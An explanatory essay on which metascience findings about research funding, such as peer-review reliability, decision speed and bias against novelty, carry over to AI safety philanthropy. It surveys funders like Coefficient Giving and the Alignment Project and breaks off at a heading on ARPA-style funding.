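# Which metascience findings on funding design apply to AI safety philanthropy

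## Who funds AI safety, and what a finding needs in order to carry over

Metascience is the empirical study of how people fund, organize and evaluate research. Metascientists who study funding compare what researchers produce under different rules, such as who reviews the proposals, how long a grant lasts, how soon applicants get an answer, and whether the money goes to a project or a person. Most of the evidence comes from large public agencies such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. These agencies have many applicants, keep records of their decisions and support work whose results appear in journals.

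AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Private donors fund much of the work done outside AI companies, through a fairly small number of foundations and funds. These funders face the same questions about funding design as public agencies, and their budgets are rising steeply. But the agencies' experience may not apply to them, because they choose grants differently and fund a different kind of work.

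Grantmakers are central to this kind of funding. They investigate possible grants for a funder and either decide on them or make the recommendation that in effect decides. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, describes looking for people to fund as a large part of the job. 80,000 Hours is a career-advice charity whose main funder is also the largest in AI safety. Grantmakers in the field judge mostly by personal heuristics, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and how similar grants turned out, and they calculate less than grantmakers in some other areas of philanthropy. At public agencies, outside scientists usually score the proposals and staff administer the process.

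Researchers always measure the effect of a funding arrangement against another arrangement, called the comparator. In metascience, the comparator is often a standard public grant chosen by a panel. AI safety is pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on the central problems, the methods or the standards of success. Donors' funding choices reflect this disagreement. One donor backs a new institute to draw top mathematicians into the field, while another gives priority to liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches.

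### The funders in late 2026

The figures below come from the 1 November version of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is one of the funders listed, and it warns that many of the numbers are best guesses from public information. "Staff" means full-time equivalents working on AI safety. The bottom row gives the totals.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | May anyone apply? |
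|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B | 75 | Only under specific calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250M | 3 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | not known | $200M | 18 | No call open |
| Macroscopic | $30M | not known | $100M | 11 | No |
| Astralis Foundation | not known | not known | $100M | 12 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M | 10 | Yes |
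| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $45M | 2 | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | not known | $40M | 1 | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M | 2 | No call open |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | 0 | $11M | 1 | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not known | not known | about $10M | 2 | Yes |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M | 2 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | 1 | Yes |
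| Sum of the rows | $566M | 511 counted | $1.85B | 140 | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and about 54% of the money expected in 2026. Both shares depend on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient's $409 million for 2025 combines two of its funds, one of which, with $85 million, covers catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a figure of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, which would lower that year's share to about 69%.

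Accounts of the $1 billion for 2026 differ. Manifund's profile of Coefficient describes it as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would include biosecurity. Manifund's source, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026), written by a managing director at Coefficient, refers to about $1 billion in AI grantmaking. By September Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to its AI work alone and counted biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far. Coefficient's share of the 2026 total falls to about 50% if the $1 billion includes that $150 million, and rises to about 62% if it doesn't but the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million fails to arrive within the year. The share can therefore be estimated only as somewhat over half.

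Commitments also differ from spending. Coefficient's larger grants run for several years (one to the research group Epoch AI covers three), so large commitments made in one year may pay for work that continues until 2029.

The rows also overlap. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now also makes small, fast grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund routed $2.77 million of its grants through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026. Several rows also share the same donors, which matters more for counting independent funders. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna is the main source of Coefficient's money, contributed $29 million to the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pools the advice of several recommenders. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, contributed the other $34 million. Both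 men are also backing Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses a similar procedure. If Muehlhauser's billion comes entirely from Moskovitz and Tuna, then with Moskovitz's other contributions the couple supply about 56% of all funding expected in 2026.

Some people also help make decisions at more than one funder, so the thirteen rows do not represent thirteen separate opinions about what is worth funding. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, and the founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety programme.

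### The three largest institutions

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. It changed its name to mark its turn towards other donors. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed over $200 million from those donors in 2025 across all causes.

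Coefficient Giving's AI commitments in technical safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving. It has also shortened its approval process, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved an initial $10 million for the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation.

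Muehlhauser describes three ways Coefficient finds grants: proposals, whether or not they respond to a call; renewals for past grantees; and new organizations that its staff think should exist and recruit founders to start. The team has moved towards recruiting founders, which takes far more staff time per dollar, and closed one of its calls for proposals to free up time for it. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. He writes that without that hire, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

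A commenter who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. He wrote that he could name five established organizations that could each absorb another $10 million, and that a fund with less experienced people was already giving to such groups after a month or two of investigation. Muehlhauser answered that a good organization may still lack money because it wants other donors, because its next project falls below Coefficient's bar, or because nobody at Coefficient has had time to look at it again. The last reason supports his case about staff, but the first two suggest that more staff alone would not close every gap the commenter had in mind.

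The OpenAI Foundation, a newcomer, is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its grants for all purposes that year totaled about $41 million, and Manifund counts none of this as AI safety funding. In June 2026 its head of AI resilience, Zaremba, announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. AI model safety, which the foundation defines as independent testing, industry standards and foundational research, is one of four areas that share this money. The others are biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

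Manifund's estimate of $250 million for 2026 therefore covers a programme broader than AI safety as most of the other funders understand it. As of 1 November the Foundation had not published a list of these grants or offered a way to apply for a grant. Its grantees may also test the products of the company that its wealth comes from, which has no close parallel at a public research agency.

Longview Philanthropy, founded by Natalie Cargill in 2018, mostly advises wealthy donors. It designs their giving strategies and recommends grants, which they fund directly or through Longview's own funds. Longview offers this service to people who give more than $1 million a year, according to its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*. A smaller part of the money passes through a fund that Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* describes as private and discretionary. The fund raised $20 million in its first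 nine months and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organizations. It shares its report on those grants with potential donors of more than $100,000, so the public cannot check its choices. The table's $200 million figure for 2026 is a target from a job advertisement that Longview has since taken down.

### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

For years, the best-known place for individuals and very new projects to apply for funding was the Long-Term Future Fund. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that also houses its successor. EA Funds, the CEA division that ran it, reports that it made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $40,000 per grant.

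 Nine years of its grants add up to about a tenth of what Coefficient committed in that one month.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left. Its managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and gave about $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund, its successor at EA Funds. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) gives three reasons for the closure: other funders had taken up much of the fund's work, the managers had other projects they thought more valuable, and the grants that most excited them (to individuals, companies, and work close to policy) created legal and reputational risk for the charity that housed the fund.

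The announcement also explains that the Long-Term Future Fund relied on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their week on research or running organizations, on the theory that people who only make grants lose touch with the work and seldom form deep views of their own. The announcement's author doubts that a shortage of evaluators' hours is the main obstacle to spending billions well, and thinks the field has a greater need for people who notice important things early. This is nearly the opposite of Muehlhauser's diagnosis. EA Funds, by contrast, appointed a full-time head for the successor fund and credits the recent success of its animal welfare fund mainly to a full-time leader and the team she hired. Neither side offers measurements to support its view.

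The new fund takes applications at any time. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000. It has promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, but none of its grants was public by 1 November.

### How well the usual description still fits

People in and around AI safety usually describe its funding as small, dependent on a few donors, discretionary and light on peer review. The funding is no longer small. Donors gave around $9 million in 2017, by 80,000 Hours' estimate, while the listed funders gave more than sixty times as much in 2025 and expect to triple that in 2026. The number of people who decide where the money goes is still small. The funders in the table have about 140 full-time equivalent staff, including support staff, or roughly $13 million of expected giving for each, and one fund plans to give $40 million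 with a staff of about one.

AI safety still depends on a few donors, though less than before. Coefficient, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together provided 89% of the listed money in 2025, and the three largest funders in 2026 are expected to provide 78%. Manifund's grants database, Trace, includes more than 800 funders, but most must be small given the largest funders' share of the total.

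The donors' fortunes may also rise and fall together. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties the next wave of money to the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, too, have much of their wealth in AI, but he gives no figures. If he is right, a fall in AI share prices would affect most of the funding sources in the table at once.

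Most of the money is still discretionary, going to organizations that a grantmaker sought out or already knew. The six funders with a general application route expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Funders with no application route open in November account for another 38%. Coefficient accounts for the remaining 54%, and although it runs calls for particular kinds of work, it finds most of its grants through its own research. However, most people who ever receive AI safety money may well have applied for it in the ordinary way. BlueDot Impact alone had made 1,276 grants by 1 November, averaging about $7,000, while Coefficient's grants averaged nearly $1.8 million in 2025.

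Peer review, in which several outside specialists score the same proposal, is still uncommon where the sums are largest, but some AI safety funders now use it. Schmidt Sciences ran three calls for academic research in 2026, the UK government's Alignment Project has pooled public and private money for grants, and two American public agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, now run a joint programme for university research on AI interpretability and control. Research on public funding agencies applies fairly closely to academics who apply to these programmes, but much less to founders recruited by Coefficient.

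### What a measured effect depends on

A finding that one way of funding research works better than another is specific to the comparator, the applicants, the outcome and the measurement period. For example, suppose an agency cuts its decision time from eight months to four, and economists find that applicants under the faster rule publish 10% more papers over the next six years.

Take the comparator. Let A stand for the average result under the four-month rule and B for the result under the old eight-month rule, so that the study has measured A − B. An AI safety fund that already answers in three weeks works under neither rule. Call its present practice C. What the fund needs to know before it adopts the agency's new procedure is A − C, and one can write this as

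A − C = (A − B) + (B − C).

The study measures the first bracket, but nobody has measured the second. If three weeks is better than eight months by a wide enough margin, the sum is negative and the fund would do worse by adopting the agency's improvement. Much of the confusion in applying metascience comes from dropping the second bracket and reading "better than a standard panel grant" as "better than whatever we do now".

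The effect is also an average over the people who applied. If they held university posts, a late answer meant some months of waiting. Someone choosing between a grant and a job offer may take the job, and then the project never starts. The same change in decision speed could therefore have a much larger effect on people in that position, or a different kind of effect.

The invented study uses a count of papers as a proxy for scientific progress because progress itself is hard to count. A safety funder wants to lower the chance of disaster, so a finding about papers is relevant only to the extent that more papers lead to safer systems. Finally, the time period matters, because an advantage that appears in the sixth year is of little use to a funder who believes that the important decisions will fall in the next three. An arrangement whose benefits come late may also look worse than its comparator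 early on.

Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors on where to give, faced a version of this problem in 2026. It had evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and relied on it for its recommendations. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, it declined to extend that judgement to the fund's successor because the team was new and the scope had changed. If a favourable finding about a fund does not automatically hold for its replacement, a finding about an American medical agency is even less likely to hold for AI safety funders.

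Such findings can still be useful. The exact size of an effect seldom carries over to a new setting, but its direction can if the cause of the effect is present in both settings. A result that depends on how people judge uncertain proposals may apply more widely than one that depends on how universities promote their staff. To tell whether a finding applies, one has to ask why the effect arose and whether the two settings differ in that respect.

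### A public agency beside AI safety philanthropy

Four differences come up again and again: scale, the applicant pool, how well one can measure outcomes, and time pressure.

The NIH spends tens of billions of dollars a year and handles tens of thousands of applications, enough for researchers to split them into groups and still detect modest differences. For all of AI safety philanthropy in 2025, Manifund could count 511 grants, from five funders with different aims and average grants ranging from about $40,000 to nearly $1.8 million. AI safety funding is also less stable. An agency's budget usually changes by a few per cent a year, so if its results change after its rules do, the new rules may be part of the reason. The AI safety total is set to triple within one year while funders open, close and rewrite their procedures, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of all these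 changes.

The agency's applicants are mostly scientists at universities and research institutes, with degrees, publication records and an employer who will still be there if the proposal fails. The agency also keeps records of everyone it turned down. Metascience depends heavily on those records, because the people who narrowly missed a grant show roughly what the winners would have done without one. AI safety funders support academics, but also people changing careers, founders, think tanks, companies and campaigners. When a grantmaker invents a project and recruits someone to lead it, there are no rejected applicants to compare the result with.

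Applicants' alternatives differ too. 80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other offers; the grantmaker thinks Coefficient would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly. The applicant pool for smaller grants looks more like that of a conventional science funder. A $1 million round on the platform grantmaking.ai in 2026 funded 33 of 581 applications, a success rate under 6%, which is lower than at many public agencies.

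Agencies fund work that produces papers, citations and patents. These are imperfect measures of scientific value, but they exist for nearly every grantee, in comparable form, and outsiders can collect them. AI safety has no such shared measure. Some grantees publish papers, while others train people, brief officials, or produce a chart that changes how journalists and governments talk about AI progress. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* argues for leaving such grants to specialists partly because "impact is hard to measure" in this area. Coefficient aims for a social return of at least 2,000 times its spending in global health and wellbeing, but it does not apply that target to AI safety. EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing, and an occasional great success to make up for the rest. The average return over a few dozen such grants therefore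 depends largely on whether they include one of the rare successes.

The biggest difference between the two settings is time pressure. A public agency expects to exist in thirty years and can wait for citations to accumulate. Many AI safety funders think that transformative AI, meaning systems that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive within a few years. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for this case, although the head of its AI work thinks most of its grants would be worth making even on longer timelines. It also argues that money given now is worth more than money given in two years, because organizations need time to hire and grow before larger sums arrive. Those sums could be very large. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together account for $37 billion to $100 billion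 of philanthropic spending a year, across all causes, once both companies are listed. Anthropic had gone public by late November 2026, according to Chen. A study of this year's grants that followed the usual academic timetable would report its results after donors had begun giving most of that money.

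## Reviewers' scores and a single grantmaker's judgement

### From proposals to a funding line

Public agencies ask researchers to judge one another's proposals. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) describes how the NIH recruits scientists in the applicant's field to assess the quality, merit and likely impact of the research. The reviewers give numerical scores, which the agency uses to rank the proposals.

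*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett et al., 2018) describes a simple peer review procedure at the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Reviewers scored each application from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). Most panels had about ten members and reviewed about 25 applications in two days. The average of the reviewers' scores, or panel mean, determined which applications received funding, and 227 of 2,063 did.

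When so few proposals succeed, the funding line lies close to the best possible score. FAS, an American science-policy group, points out that one very negative review can then keep a proposal from being funded even if almost every other reviewer liked it. Suppose nine reviewers give a proposal 1.4 and the tenth gives it 4.0, where lower is better. The mean is 1.66, so the proposal misses a funding line of 1.5 even though nine of the ten reviewers scored it better than that.

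The NIH also converts the panel's score into a percentile that ranks the proposal against others, with lower numbers being better. Its institutes fund proposals at or below a cutoff percentile.

### What the scores predict

If reviewers can tell which research will succeed, proposals with better scores should lead to more productive grants. Li and Agha tested this in *Big names or big ideas* (2015), using more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better percentile scores consistently had more citations, and defenders of peer review thought this vindicated it.

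Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They objected that the sample included many grants with percentiles worse than 40, which would have had no chance of funding by 2016, and kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better. Within this group, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When a grant from the more cited half was paired with one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score only about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Of the grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

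Going by these figures, a score is a weak guide to any single grant, but the average differences are larger than the figures suggest. Each percentile point of worse score went with about 9.6 fewer citations, so a grant at the 5th percentile received about 96 more on average than one at the 15th, and the median grant received only about 128. But individual grants missed their predicted totals by around 600 citations. An agency with thousands of grants would notice a gain of 96 per grant, but for a funder with thirty grants, luck alone would move the average by about 110. Part of the gain may not come from reviewers' skill, because citations per paper rose over the decades while funding lines tightened. However, Li and Agha checked for this and found that the year of the award made no difference to the relationship between scores and citations.

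AI safety funders hope for a few great successes, so they care more about whether scores pick out exceptional work than about average citations. Lauer and colleagues (2015) looked at 6,873 grants from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute and asked which ones led to a paper among the most cited tenth. According to Wang (2026), *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, when one grant that led to such a paper was paired with one that didn't, the percentile picked the right grant 52% of the time. Other results are more favourable. For example, scores at the American Institute of Biological Sciences correlated moderately with later citations. But Guthrie and colleagues (2018) reviewed 105 studies and concluded that peer review is "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

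### The missing outcomes of rejected proposals

Nearly all of this evidence covers only funded proposals. If a panel correctly removed the worst 80% of proposals and then ranked the rest at random, a study of its funded grants would show no relation between score and success, and readers might conclude that the panel was useless. Lindner and Nakamura argue that correlations among funded grants are therefore not a valid test of review. Agencies also fund some proposals that scored below the cutoff, but they don't choose these at random, and they often renegotiate a project after reviewers have scored it.

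Extra money from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act gave researchers a partial solution to this problem. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded 165 grants that its ranking would have rejected, alongside 458 that met the funding cutoff. The extra grants earned about as many citations per dollar as the others. This fits the view that rankings near the cutoff mean little, but it doesn't show how proposals far below it would have done.

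Wang found a better source in the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Among 10,625 papers that the conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, those with the highest average review scores later received more citations than a random selection would have. This held whether he selected a small or a larger number of them. So an average of three to five reviews can help predict which rejected papers will be cited more, in a field close to much of technical AI safety. However, the reviewers were judging finished papers, which should be easier than judging plans, and Wang could trace later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers.

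In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a synthesis of 52 experiments inside working review systems, Boudreau (2026) concludes that reviewers are fairly good at filtering out weak work and much worse at ranking what remains. This fits most of the results above. In one experiment, editors sent out a paper with deliberate errors. Reviewers named only a minority of the errors, yet just 15 of 203 reviews recommended acceptance. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a grant proposal was fundable 81–82% of the time for poorer applications and 33–35% of the time for the best ones. Some of that gap is due to chance, because two reviewers who each rate most proposals unfundable will often give the same proposal that rating by chance.

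This weakness matters more to a funder that must refuse many good proposals. The grantmaking.ai round that funded 33 of 581 applications probably had to choose among many sound ones, which is where scores help least. According to Muehlhauser, Coefficient leaves money unspent when nobody has time to investigate. A funder in that position would benefit more from a reliable way to screen out weak proposals than from a precise ranking.

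### How much depends on who reviews

A proposal's score also depends on who reviews it. Metascientists define the reliability of scores as how closely they would agree if other reviewers judged the same proposals, on a scale from 0 to 1. They usually measure it with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than from differing opinions of the same proposal.

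Pier and colleagues (2018) imitated the NIH's procedure, had several reviewers rate the same applications, and found almost no agreement. But the applications were all fairly strong, and reliability can fall to zero when proposals differ little in quality, even if the reviewers are skilled. Statisticians who used the full range of proposals at two agencies have since estimated reliability at above 0.6. Some schemes also have high agreement, including the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships and training grants, which Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) studied in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*.

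Even moderate noise in reviewers' scores can change many funding decisions. Graves and colleagues (2011) used the scores from an Australian competition with 2,705 applications to simulate the results with other reviewers. Of the 620 winners, 59% would sometimes have lost, and only 9% of all applications won every time. In an earlier study that Wang cites, even the best-ranked proposal would have lost its grant in 9% to 35% of cases with a different pair of reviewers.

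The number of reviewers also affects how reliable their scores are. UKRI (2025), the UK's largest public research funder, was offering fellowships to study how AI is changing science. It judged that the field was too new to have enough established figures to review the applications, so it trialled distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience* (2025) reports that the process took 53–65% less time than a typical call. It also produced far more reviews per proposal than usual, which let the unit compare small groups of reviewers with large ones. The intraclass correlation, a measure of the scores' reliability, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine.

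The published summary doesn't specify whether that figure describes a single review or the average of several. But recruiting more reviewers gives no reason for one reviewer to agree more with another. An increase with more reviewers fits only the reliability of the average, because individual errors partly cancel out.

The Spearman-Brown formula describes how this works. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability

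R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Turning the formula round gives the reliability of a single UK review from the figure for three:

r = 0.4 / (3 − 2 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 2.2 ≈ 0.18.

With nine reviewers, the formula then predicts 9 × 0.18 / (1 + 8 × 0.18), or about 0.66, close to the reported 0.7. The table extends the calculation, and its last column compares the variance of the error in the average score with the variance of the real differences between proposals.

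| Reviewers | Reliability of the average | Error variance ÷ real variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 14 | 0.76 | 0.3 |

Norwegian data suggest that the UK figures are typical. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four funders. A single review had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29. A proposal's average score, usually based on three to five reviews, had a reliability between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to about 15 reviewers per proposal.

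The formula assumes that reviewers make independent errors and are all trying to measure the same thing. A trial at the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German research funder, casts doubt on the second assumption. Stafford, a psychologist who helped evaluate the trial, reports in *Distributed Peer Review* that no number of extra reviewers would have produced a stable ranking. Under the formula, that would require a single review to have a reliability of practically zero. Stafford suspects that reviewers' scores had little in common because they applied different standards, with some caring about methods and others about impact.

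### One grantmaker against several reviewers

Many AI safety grants depend mainly on one person's investigation. It would be unfair to assume that this person's judgement is only as reliable as a single reviewer's score, which has a reliability of about 0.18. Reviewers mostly judge a document, whereas a grantmaker can call the applicant, ask former colleagues about them, compare the plan with other groups' current work, and suggest changes before deciding.

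In the table, going from one reviewer to three cuts the error variance from 4.5 to 1.5. A lone grantmaker would therefore match three ordinary reviewers only if the calls, references and field knowledge removed two thirds of the error variance in a single review. Matching nine reviewers would require removing eight ninths.

In-depth reviews in Norway had only 6% less disagreement than ordinary ones, and reviewers whom funders picked for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% *more*. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that experts notice more of the questions on which informed people differ. More reading and knowledge therefore don't seem to reduce disagreement by anything like two thirds. But all of these reviewers were working from applications. Reviewers' consistent habits, such as severity, explained just 3% of the variation in disagreement, while 24% came from the applications,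 some of which divided reviewers much more than others. If a proposal divides people because it is vague, one phone call to the applicant may help more than another five readers. Over half of the variation came from particular reviewers' reactions to particular proposals, or from chance, and a conversation might well make those reactions stronger.

A funder could measure how closely its grantmakers agree fairly cheaply, by having two of them investigate the same twenty projects independently and comparing their ratings. No AI safety funder appears to have published such a test. Coefficient's approval step doesn't measure this, because the second person presumably sees the first one's case for the grant before deciding. Even if the two grantmakers agreed closely, they might both favor the wrong projects.

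### Novelty, distance and changes of direction

Averaging more reviews doesn't remove a bias that most reviewers share. Guthrie and colleagues found that the best-documented effect of grant review is a bias against innovative work. This is worrying for AI safety, which still lacks agreed methods. Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned reviewers to proposals and found that highly novel proposals received lower scores. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, cite similar results from a Swiss programme and from the European Research Council, where applicants with a record of risky research were less likely to win. In Japan, however, competitive project grants produced more novel work on average than money that institutions distributed internally, but only among high-status researchers.

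In the 2016 experiment, small differences in the distance between a reviewer's expertise and the proposal also moved scores by almost a whole point, enough to reorder many of the proposals. Stafford found no link between reviewers' expertise and their scores in the Volkswagen trial, where applicants had written interdisciplinary proposals for readers outside their own discipline. The effect may therefore depend on the kind of proposal.

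Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) found that NIH reviewers also appear to penalize scientists who move to a new line of work when applying to renew a grant. Lane and colleagues (2022) found that when evaluators see one another's opinions, negative information influences them more than positive information.

A funder without a panel avoids some of this, because there is no average for one low score to pull down, and a grantmaker who likes an unusual proposal doesn't have to persuade colleagues. Programme directors at ARPA-E, the US agency for advanced energy research, have this freedom and tend to choose proposals that divided the reviewers. A grantmaker has less freedom where a second person must approve the grant, since that person's doubts can stop it.

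The other biases may well persist with a single grantmaker. As Boudreau puts it, review judges new knowledge on the basis of existing knowledge, and that applies equally to one person. Distance from the grantmaker's expertise could do more harm than it does in a panel, where someone else may know the subject. A single grantmaker could be more or less open to changes of direction than a panel. A grantmaker who has followed someone's work for years may trust them to abandon a plan that isn't working, but one who backed the old plan may also feel that the grantee has broken a promise. Renewals are one of Coefficient's main ways of finding grants, so its records could help settle the question.

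When one grantmaker handles a whole subject at a fund, a blind spot that a panel would average out can exclude a line of research entirely. Applicants can try another funder, but this helps less in a field where one institution supplies over half the money.

### Expert review in AI safety

The largest test of outside review in the field is the UK government's Alignment Project, which its AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute checked each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team, invited 101 full proposals, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the proposals, and 60 projects won grants.

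So most of the selection took place before the in-depth expert review. The initial check removed about seven applications in eight, while the experts and the board rejected only 41 of the 101 that reached them. This order makes sense if reviewers filter better than they rank and the initial check was sound. Helping applicants before the review also makes the programme more like a grantmaker's investigation than an NIH panel, because applicants with a good idea get a chance to improve a poor application.

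The winners include two economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI control. So expert review did not keep out newcomers to alignment. But both hold named chairs at leading universities, and the Japanese evidence suggests that competitions may tolerate novelty specifically from famous researchers. The announcement doesn't report how many reviewers read each proposal or how much they agreed. If the institute kept the scores and followed both the 41 rejected projects and the 60 winners, it could run the comparison that most studies of public agencies could not.

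The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropies set up in 2023, has also run open calls. In one set of awards, it gave over $5 million to 11 projects chosen from more than 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, now manages the fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* refers to a "rigorous review process" but does not identify the reviewers.

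### Reviewers and applicants who know one another

Expert review is hardest to arrange on topics with few experts, and AI safety has many such topics. Stafford notes that when only a handful of people work on a topic, they are sure to be collaborators or rivals. The people who understand a proposal best therefore have the most reason to favour or resent it. AI safety funders also have to consider company interests. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and some of the grants may lead to findings about OpenAI's products.

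A panel member with a conflict of interest can leave the scoring to the others, but when a fund has only one grantmaker for a subject, stepping aside may leave nobody able to decide. References can have conflicts too, because the colleagues who can say most about an applicant are often friends, competitors or grantees of the same fund. Conflicts are harder to avoid in AI safety because some people have roles at more than one funder, so an applicant may meet the same person at two of them. Even when stepping aside is impractical, funders could reduce the problem by publishing who decided each grant and what connection they had with the applicant.

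Distributed peer review deals with a shortage of neutral experts in another way, by spreading influence over many people. If every applicant reviews nine proposals, every proposal gets nine reviews, however few senior experts are available. This helps because finding nine reviewers by ordinary means is exceptionally hard, as Coe writes in *Metascience comes of age*. Distributed review of the Alignment Project's 101 full proposals would have required 909 reviews, but only nine from each applicant.

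An applicant could try to win by marking down competitors. The Volkswagen evaluators looked for this and found no sign of it. Confidence was lower in the UK trial, where 66.2% of survey respondents strongly disagreed that the process would find appropriate reviewers for their application. The government still plans to use the method across all of UKRI's research councils, according to RoRI's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience*. An AI safety funder could copy it most easily in a call for academic research, where applicants have comparable training. It would suit policy work less well, because rival groups may disagree about the goal. It has no use when a grantmaker recruits a founder to start a specific organization.

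### Grantmakers from one background

People who make grants in AI safety also tend to have similar career backgrounds. One policy advocate, whose organization relied on donors in the field, reviewed public biographies of AI safety staff at five of its main funders, before Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient. None of the staff seemed to have made grants at a conventional foundation, and people with research backgrounds outnumbered political advocates by about four to one. The advocate argued that such teams find research easier to appreciate than campaigning and so give it too much of the money. The advocate proposed that grantmakers use a written list of criteria with points for each, and that they be required to explain in writing when they override the total.

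Defenders of the present approach can reply that conventional experience may not transfer. The advocate's model was a set of public competitions for homelessness services, where a funder can count how many clients found housing or health insurance. AI policy work has few results that can be counted this way. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund also considered closeness to research a qualification.

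There is only modest evidence that written criteria help reviewers. In the experiments that Boudreau reviewed, training and checklists did little to change reviewers' judgements. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria to make scores only slightly more consistent. A funder still has good reason to publish criteria, even if they hardly change which grants it makes, because applicants would know what it wants and outsiders would have something definite to criticize.

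The stronger part of the complaint concerns shared errors. Suppose half the error variance in each grantmaker's judgement comes from errors shared by everyone with the same background, and half from errors of their own. Averaging nine such grantmakers would remove only 44% of the error variance, compared with 89% if none of their errors were shared. The shared half would remain however many people of the same background the funder added. A reliability figure would not reveal the problem, because grantmakers who make the same mistake still agree with each other. A funder that hires people with different backgrounds should therefore expect its grantmakers to agree less often, even if its decisions improve.

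## How far AI safety funders work like ARPA

### A temporary director and a technical goal

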